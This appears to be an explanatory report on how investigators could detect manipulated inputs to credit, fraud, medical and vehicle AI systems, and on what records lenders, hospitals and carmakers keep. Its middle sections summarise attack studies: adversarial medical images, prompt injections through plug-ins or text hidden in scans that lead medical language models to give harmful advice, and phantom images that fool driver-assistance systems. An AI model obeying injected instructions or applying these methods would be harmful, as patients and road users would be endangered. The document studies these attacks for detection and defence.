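Credit applicants have a reason to change the data that a credit model scores. An applicant may inflate their income, leave out a debt, or pay off a credit card just before applying. Paying off the card is honest, but it may improve the score as much as a lie would. A stored application shows what the applicant reported, but the lender needs payslips, bank statements or later repayments to check whether it was true.

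Many applications together can reveal manipulation that no single application shows. Suppose a lender requires an income of 30,000 euros, and 400 applicants report between 29,000 and 29,999 euros while 1,000 report between 30,000 and 30,999. If each group would normally have about 700 people, then roughly 300 applicants probably raised their figures, presumably to qualify, though some may have rounded up without knowing about the minimum. The lender cannot tell from these data which 300 they were, but it could ask everyone just above the minimum for proof of income.

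Mark Garmaise's *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (2015) found that significantly more US mortgage borrowers reported personal assets just above round-number thresholds than just below them. Those above the thresholds were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments, when the average rate in the sample was 20 per cent. Where nobody had verified the assets, the difference was more than 40 points. Innocent rounding alone should not make borrowers so much worse at repaying, so the repayment data make it a much less convincing explanation.

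Bank employees can manipulate inputs too. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl studied more than 240,000 loan applications at a large European bank that paid loan officers based on the volume of loans they made. When an application failed to reach the required score, officers often changed the inputs and ran the model again. Loans with more of these scoring attempts were more likely to default.

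The researchers could discover this only because the bank had kept every trial. If it had stored just the final version of each application, the log would have contained ordinary applications that passed. A lender should therefore record each change to an application, who made it and what score it produced. The insurer should do the same if its app lets claimants replace a photograph after seeing an estimate.

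US credit law already requires lenders to keep many of these inputs. They must generally keep a consumer's application, and other recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision. Regulators wrote this rule to help detect discrimination, but the same records can help detect manipulation. The EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from that category.

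### Fraud models

Fraudsters can learn about a bank's defences from how it responds to purchases. Someone with a list of stolen card numbers may make very small purchases to find out which cards still work, then keep later purchases below the amount that seems to trigger a check. Each purchase may look ordinary for the card's owner. The bank has a better chance of finding the scheme if it stores the device, network address and merchant for every attempt, including those it declined, because many unrelated cards may share a device, address or merchant.

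Stolen logins make the identity fields in a record misleading. FINRA reports a notable increase in account takeovers, according to Almazora. Criminals increasingly use the logins of brokers' representatives, which give access to every account a representative handles. They then trade to push up the prices of small companies' shares or thinly traded options. Those trades would appear in the log as the representative's. As with the account staff-052, investigators would need other evidence, such as the device used and the time of the login.

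A bank often never learns whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent, and stored model inputs cannot supply that information. If the bank trains its next fraud model only on the payments it allowed, the training data will contain few examples of the frauds the old model caught. The bank can reduce this problem by contacting a random sample of customers whose payments it blocked and recording their answers.

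### What makes financial records useful, and what they cost

Records from different firms are much more useful if investigators can combine them. Finance has common codes for companies and securities, synchronised clocks, and in the US a database that lets regulators follow stock and options orders across firms. A market regulator can see what each side of a trade sent and when, unlike the regulator in the earlier financial-adviser example. But the US database does not include futures, and the EU has no single store of all orders, so national authorities there request them from each venue.

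Insurers have nothing similar for photographs. If a fraudster sent 30 versions of a photograph of one damaged door to ten insurers, three to each, a detector that needs 15 similar pictures to raise an alarm would miss the attack at every insurer. It would raise an alarm if the insurers shared a query store.

Such a system is expensive. The CAT's initial budget for 2025 was about $250 million, not including what brokers spent on reporting to it. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost the industry a total of about $1.7 billion a year, though much of that would replace existing reporting costs. The industry has fought over who should pay, and in July 2025 a US appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 plan for dividing the bill between exchanges and brokers.

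Keeping the records in one place also makes them a target, because one stolen database could reveal the trading of millions of people. The SEC's decision to remove names and addresses from the CAT reduces that risk but does not eliminate it. A shared store of claim photographs would raise the same concern, and insurers would also have to agree on one embedding model.

Insurers could begin by sharing warnings instead of raw data. FINRA opened a centre for exchanging information about fraud and cyberattacks in March 2026, and more than 1,300 member firms had joined by November. In the same way, insurers could circulate the hashes of doctored photographs and the wording of injected sentences.

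## Input records in medical devices and road vehicles

Hospitals store most of the scans that their AI systems read, because the scans are part of patients' medical records, while cars delete nearly everything their cameras record. This difference largely determines which attacks an investigator could trace in each field.

### Who would alter a medical input

In a 2019 *Science* article, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues asked who would have a reason to deceive medical AI, and found the clearest motive in US billing. Doctors and hospitals bill insurers using standard codes that describe each visit, and the insurers' software helps decide whether to pay. Some providers "upcode", or bill for a more expensive service than they performed. The article's figure for all medical fraud is $250 billion.

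Some manipulation involves no false statement. The Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised doctors not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It suggested billing instead for the specific diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Those codes are all accurate, so an insurer that checked them against the patient's notes would find nothing wrong.

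Other people have different motives:

- A doctor who is certain that a patient needs a strong painkiller might add phrases to the record that get the prescription past an insurer's risk model.
- A company testing a drug might alter the scans taken after treatment so that an algorithm measures an improvement.
- An insurer might want a diagnostic model to find less disease, since it would then pay for less treatment.

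The first two are hypothetical cases from the *Science* article. The third follows from a remark in an earlier paper, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), that both payers and providers could gain from influencing a trusted model.

The *Science* article also describes how fraud might escalate. If an insurer paid to remove a mole only when a classifier found signs of cancer in a photograph, fraudsters might first send photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer then began to check whose skin was in the picture, the fraudsters might alter photographs of the right patient instead. In the team's demonstration, a change too small to notice moved a classifier from more than 99 per cent confidence that a harmless mole was benign to 100 per cent confidence that it was malignant. The team also fooled classifiers for eye disease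 and collapsed lungs.

In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no such sophisticated attack in real health care. They were unsure how early to intervene, because rules written too soon might guard against the wrong threats and slow useful technology.

### Why looking at the scan is not enough

A second opinion may not reveal that a scan was altered. Specialists often disagree about borderline images, so if an attacker alters only those, a conflicting opinion can be mistaken for honest disagreement.

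In 2021, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* tested a model and human readers on altered mammograms. The researchers used a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. It changed the parts of each mammogram that mattered for the diagnosis, so that signs of cancer appeared or disappeared. The diagnostic model gave wrong answers for the altered images in 69.1 per cent of the cases it had originally got right. Five breast radiologists then tried to identify the altered images, and their individual detection rates ranged from 29 to 71 per cent.

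The study tested only one diagnostic model on a small test set, and it did not measure how much the fakes would have changed the radiologists' own diagnoses. In the mole demonstration, a dermatologist could have overruled the classifier because the mole still looked like the same harmless mole. An altered mammogram, however, shows a different disease, so a radiologist who trusts the picture may make the same mistake as the model.

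### A hash taken at the scanner

In 2018 Finlayson and colleagues thought that verifying images at every stage between the scanner and the model would be extremely costly. In 2019 they proposed a simpler method, in which the scanner computes a hash of each image at capture and the hospital stores the hash securely. Investigators can later compare it with a hash of the image the model received. If the two differ, the image changed somewhere between the scanner and the model.

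A hospital that checks the hash at several points can also find out roughly where the change happened. In this invented example, a model wrongly reports a tumour in a chest scan:

| Point on the route | Time | Hash of the image | Same as at the scanner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, at capture | 09:12 | 5e1c | |
| Archive, on arrival | 09:14 | 5e1c | Yes |
| Archive, when the model requests the scan | 13:40 | a907 | No |
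| Model's server, on receipt | 13:40 | a907 | No |

The image changed while it was in the archive, between 09:14 and 13:40. The investigator can ignore the scanner and the network, and check which accounts opened the file during that time. To learn what changed, the investigator needs an unaltered copy, perhaps from the scanner's disk or a backup.

The scanner has to compute the first hash of a CT scan. If a hospital first hashes the scan when it reaches the archive, the hash will match even if somebody altered the scan on the way. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues showed in *CT-GAN* (2019) that scans can be intercepted in transit, by doing so on a hospital's internal network with the hospital's permission.

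Hospitals also change image files for good reasons, such as correcting a misspelt name or compressing old scans. If the hash covers the whole file, each correction looks like tampering, so the scanner should hash the picture and the patient details separately. Whenever the archive compresses an image, it should record a new hash linked to the old one. The model's software usually shrinks the picture as well, so it should check the hash first.

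Several kinds of manipulation would still pass the check:

- Somebody changes the scene before capture. Finlayson and colleagues point out that rotating an image slightly can be enough to fool a classifier, and a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle.
- Somebody photographs or scans the wrong patient. The image is genuine and nobody has changed it since.
- An intruder controls the scanner, which then hashes an altered image as if it were the original.
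- Somebody manipulates billing codes or notes. A person types these, so there is no original measurement to compare them with.
- The input is untouched and the fault lies in a poisoned model.

The 2018 paper notes that X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software can compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones to detect whether it belongs to someone else. This identity check does not catch an adversarial example, which can leave the identifying features unchanged, but a hash reveals that the image was altered.

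### Prompt injection in clinical language models

Clinical language models take in text from many sources, and a patient or doctor sees only part of it. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in December 2025, considers injections that arrive through compromised plug-ins, retrieval systems or other software between the user and the model.

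The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient asks for advice. They ran each scenario three times on each of three inexpensive commercial models, both with and without an injection, which gave 108 dialogues of each kind. Some injections included invented medical evidence. With the injection, the models gave the harmful advice in 102 of the 108 dialogues (94 per cent), and in 75 they kept to it when the patient asked further questions. In the most dangerous scenarios, such as recommending thalidomide in pregnancy, the attack succeeded in 33 of 36 dialogues. In a smaller test of three leading models of the time, it succeeded in 14 of 15. Newer models resist injection better, so these rates are probably too high for current systems.

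As with the insurer's agent, a log of the conversation alone would miss the injected text.

Harmful answers can also look reasonable. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that manipulated models recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers, and could give plausible reasons for wrong conclusions. Most of the unmanipulated models also sometimes advised against a vaccine, for example when the patient was seriously ill. An investigator who reads a single recommendation against a vaccine therefore cannot tell an attack from the model's usual caution without replaying the case.

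An attacker can also put instructions in the scan. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025) used 594 attacks to test four models that read both images and text. All four were vulnerable, including to instructions that were hard for a person to notice in the image. A log of the text alone would miss such an instruction. Checking the image against the scanner's hash would reveal the change if somebody added the instruction after capture, but not if the instruction was on a label in view of the camera.

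### What FDA recommends that device makers log

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices, including those that contain AI. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced a June 2025 version, describes what manufacturers should include when they apply for approval. Most of the document consists of recommendations, but the law requires makers of internet-capable devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after sale.

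On logging, FDA recommends that manufacturers:

- design devices so that users can detect, log and time both successful and suspected attacks;
- create log files securely and store them away from the device;
- document where the logs are, what format they use, and how the device archives or overwrites them;
- make sure that automated security software can read them;
- let authorised users obtain a machine-readable record of software changes.

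The FDA's examples of security events are configuration changes, network anomalies, login attempts and unusual traffic, none of which is a model input. If an altered scan reached a diagnostic model from the usual archive through the usual account, a device that logged only these kinds of events would have nothing to record.

The FDA recommends that devices verify that incoming data has not been modified in transit or storage, and check that values fall within safe limits. It warns that cryptographic checks "do not verify data validity". It also says that manufacturers should not rely on simple error-detecting codes for security, because these catch accidental damage but not deliberate changes. A hospital that wants to fingerprint its scans therefore needs a cryptographic hash, and preferably a digital signature from the scanner.

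FDA's separate January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices does name data poisoning and model evasion among the threats manufacturers should consider. A manufacturer that follows both documents could reasonably log each of its model's decisions as an event. The log entry could refer to the input image by its hash instead of copying it, because the hospital already stores the image.

### What a car records

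An event data recorder stores a few seconds of data around a crash, usually in the unit that controls the airbags. Regulators designed it to show how a crash happened and how well the car protected people. Automated driving raised the further question of whether the car or the driver was in control, so the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules added a second record, the data storage system for automated driving. UN Regulation 157 requires this system in cars with automated lane keeping, which can steer and brake on motorways without the driver's constant attention.

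| Record | What starts it | What it contains | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder | A crash | Speed, accelerator and brake for five seconds beforehand, force of the impact, seat belts, airbags | Not required |
| Event data recorder under UN Regulation 160 | A crash | Similar data | Not required |
| Automated-driving storage under UN Regulation 157 | Certain events while automated lane keeping is in use | Switching on and off, requests that the driver take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, serious failures, with the date, time and software version | Not required |
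| Automated-driving storage under draft UN Regulation 185 | A triggering event | Data about the automated driving system | Seven seconds before to seven seconds after, under an April 2026 proposal |

In December 2024, US regulators decided to extend the recording from five seconds to 20 for future vehicles, with ten readings a second instead of two. The text of Regulation 160 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes some details for privacy, including the car's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time. An investigator would therefore need a police report or another source to work out which road signs the car had passed.

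Regulation 185 would cover automated driving generally. It would require automated vehicles to carry a system that records safety-relevant data and makes it available for oversight (UN News, 2026). The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

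The images are the most important addition for anyone investigating an attack. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the UN's working group on recorders agreed to make images mandatory in the April correction. Later edits also changed the recording requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, so manufacturers should rely on the final June text.

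The US does not apply UN vehicle regulations directly, but it takes part in a parallel agreement on global technical regulations. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, asked for public comment on that agreement's version of the automated-driving regulation. NHTSA would have to write its own rule to make that version binding in the US. China has a separate mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires data storage in cars with automated driving.

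*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes the UN's work as defining the data needed to monitor safety and investigate incidents. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that people could also use the data to settle liability, but that this was not the main aim. None of these aims specifically includes finding an attacker, which is a reason not to expect too much of these records.

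### Could the records reveal an altered sign or a projected image?

Researchers have shown that stickers on a road sign can make a classifier misread it. Nassi and colleagues found in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) that commercial driver-assistance systems treated pictures projected onto the road or shown briefly on a digital billboard as real objects or signs. Both attacks are physical, so they leave no trail of trial queries.

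Suppose somebody projects the figure of a person onto a motorway. A car using automated lane keeping brakes hard, and the car behind narrowly misses it. Its record under Regulation 157 might contain these invented entries:

```
TIME       EVENT                             SOFTWARE
14:06:22   automated lane keeping on         7.2.1
14:31:07   emergency manoeuvre started       7.2.1
14:31:09   emergency manoeuvre ended         7.2.1
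14:33:40   driver switched the system off    7.2.1
```

The investigator can establish that the system was in control and that it braked by itself. The four lines would be the same whether a deer had run across the road or the software had mistaken a shadow for a person. The event data recorder would probably contain nothing, since there was no impact. If nobody kept the camera images, the vehicle's records cannot show why it braked.

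The results for three invented attacks differ a good deal:

| Attack | Event data recorder | Regulation 157 record | Images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered stop sign at the junction where the car crashes | The car did not slow down | Whether the system was in control | Probably show the sign |
| Altered speed limit sign one kilometre before the crash | The car was going too fast | Whether the system was in control | Do not show the sign |
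| Projected person that makes the car brake, without a crash | Probably nothing | The time of the emergency manoeuvre | Show the figure, if braking counts as a trigger |

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping on roads without junctions, so the first attack would normally involve a different system. The comparison still shows what such records could establish.

The images do not show the altered speed limit sign, because a car travelling at 80 km/h covers only 156 metres in seven seconds and would have passed the sign about 45 seconds before the crash. Manufacturers could fill this gap with little storage by saving a small picture of each sign the system reads, along with the limit it read. An uncompressed colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels takes up 12 KB, so a car that reads 200 signs a day would produce about 450 MB in six months. The pictures would contain few passers-by, but together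 they would reveal where the car had been.

A system that saves camera pictures too infrequently can miss a projected figure. If it saves one picture a second and the figure is visible for half a second, the chance of recording it is one in two. If the figure was recorded, data from other sensors can help an investigator explain it. If the camera shows a person but the radar or laser scanner measured only flat road at that spot, a projection is much more likely than a pedestrian. A poster of a person on the back of a van could also fool the camera, but those sensors would have measured the van.

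An altered sign may still be there the next day, when police can photograph it and engineers can test the same software on it. A projected figure disappears when somebody switches off the projector, so the car's images may be the only evidence, particularly if nobody was driving. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), an engineering standard, makes the same point about collisions in general.

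### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida shows how much can depend on a vehicle's stored data and on who holds it. The dispute concerned a distracted driver and the design of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and nobody alleged an attack.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

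The Washington Post reported in August 2025 how the plaintiffs obtained the car's data. Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent a record of it, including camera footage, to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. The police and the plaintiffs asked for the data for years, and Tesla said it could not find the record. An expert hired by the plaintiffs then recovered traces of the upload from the car's Autopilot computer. Tesla later found the record on its servers. It denied hiding the data on purpose.

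The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that the car had detected obstacles ahead but had not adequately warned the driver. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator. The jury could not determine from the data how much blame each deserved, but it could consider what the car had detected as well as what McGee remembered.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee mainly responsible and Tesla partly responsible. It ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a law firm that represents defendants, calls the verdict the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to the operation of Autopilot. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it.

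Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-oriented legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award violates Florida law and due process because Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

The camera footage would have been the obvious place to check whether somebody had altered a sign at that intersection, but the plaintiffs went years without it. The car's computer did keep evidence of an upload. A small record of every upload and deletion, stored where the manufacturer cannot change it, would let crash investigators learn within days what data exist and whom to ask for them.

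### How the two sectors compare

| | US hospitals | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| What they store | Scans in full, plus the device's security events | Speed and braking around a crash, automated-driving events, and sometimes images |
| Where | The hospital's archive, with device logs ideally stored elsewhere | In the car, on the manufacturer's servers, or both |
| Who can read it | Hospital staff, and patients on request | In the US, the owner and anyone with the owner's consent or a court order can read the crash recorder. The manufacturer controls what is on its servers |
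| How long it lasts | Often years. Mammograms must last at least five | Crash data last until a later event overwrites them, but the recorder locks them if an airbag inflates. Regulation 157 requires room for 2,500 events, or about six months of use |

Hospitals are better able than carmakers to investigate an attack that nobody noticed at the time. If a security company publishes a new way of altering mammograms, a hospital can search five years of mammograms for signs of it, much as the insurer searched its old letters. A carmaker cannot search for an altered sign that caused no crash unless it collected images from ordinary driving. Some carmakers collect such images to train their systems, but they keep only the images they want for training.

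A hospital's archive may hold a scan but no record of which model version processed it or of the shrunken image the model received, which weakens the link between the image and the decision. For vehicles, by contrast, Regulation 157 ties each event to a software version and a time, but not to the image that prompted it.

Outsiders have better access to records from cars than to those from medical devices. US rules require manufacturers to ensure that a tool for reading their crash recorders is commercially available. For automated driving, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a requirement that investigators be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the data are stored in the car or elsewhere. Hospitals share scans in a common format, but Finlayson and colleagues found in 2018 that health records varied greatly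 between vendors and that there was no universal way to verify that a message was unaltered.

Physical damage to records is a problem mainly for cars, where a fire after a crash can destroy the recorder and its data. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in November 2026 the Netherlands submitted a plan for further UN work on recorders, which covers more sensitive triggers, additional types of data and the survival of data in such fires. More sensitive triggers would help with attacks as well as accidents, because a car that brakes for a projected figure and hits nothing would be more likely to keep a record of it.
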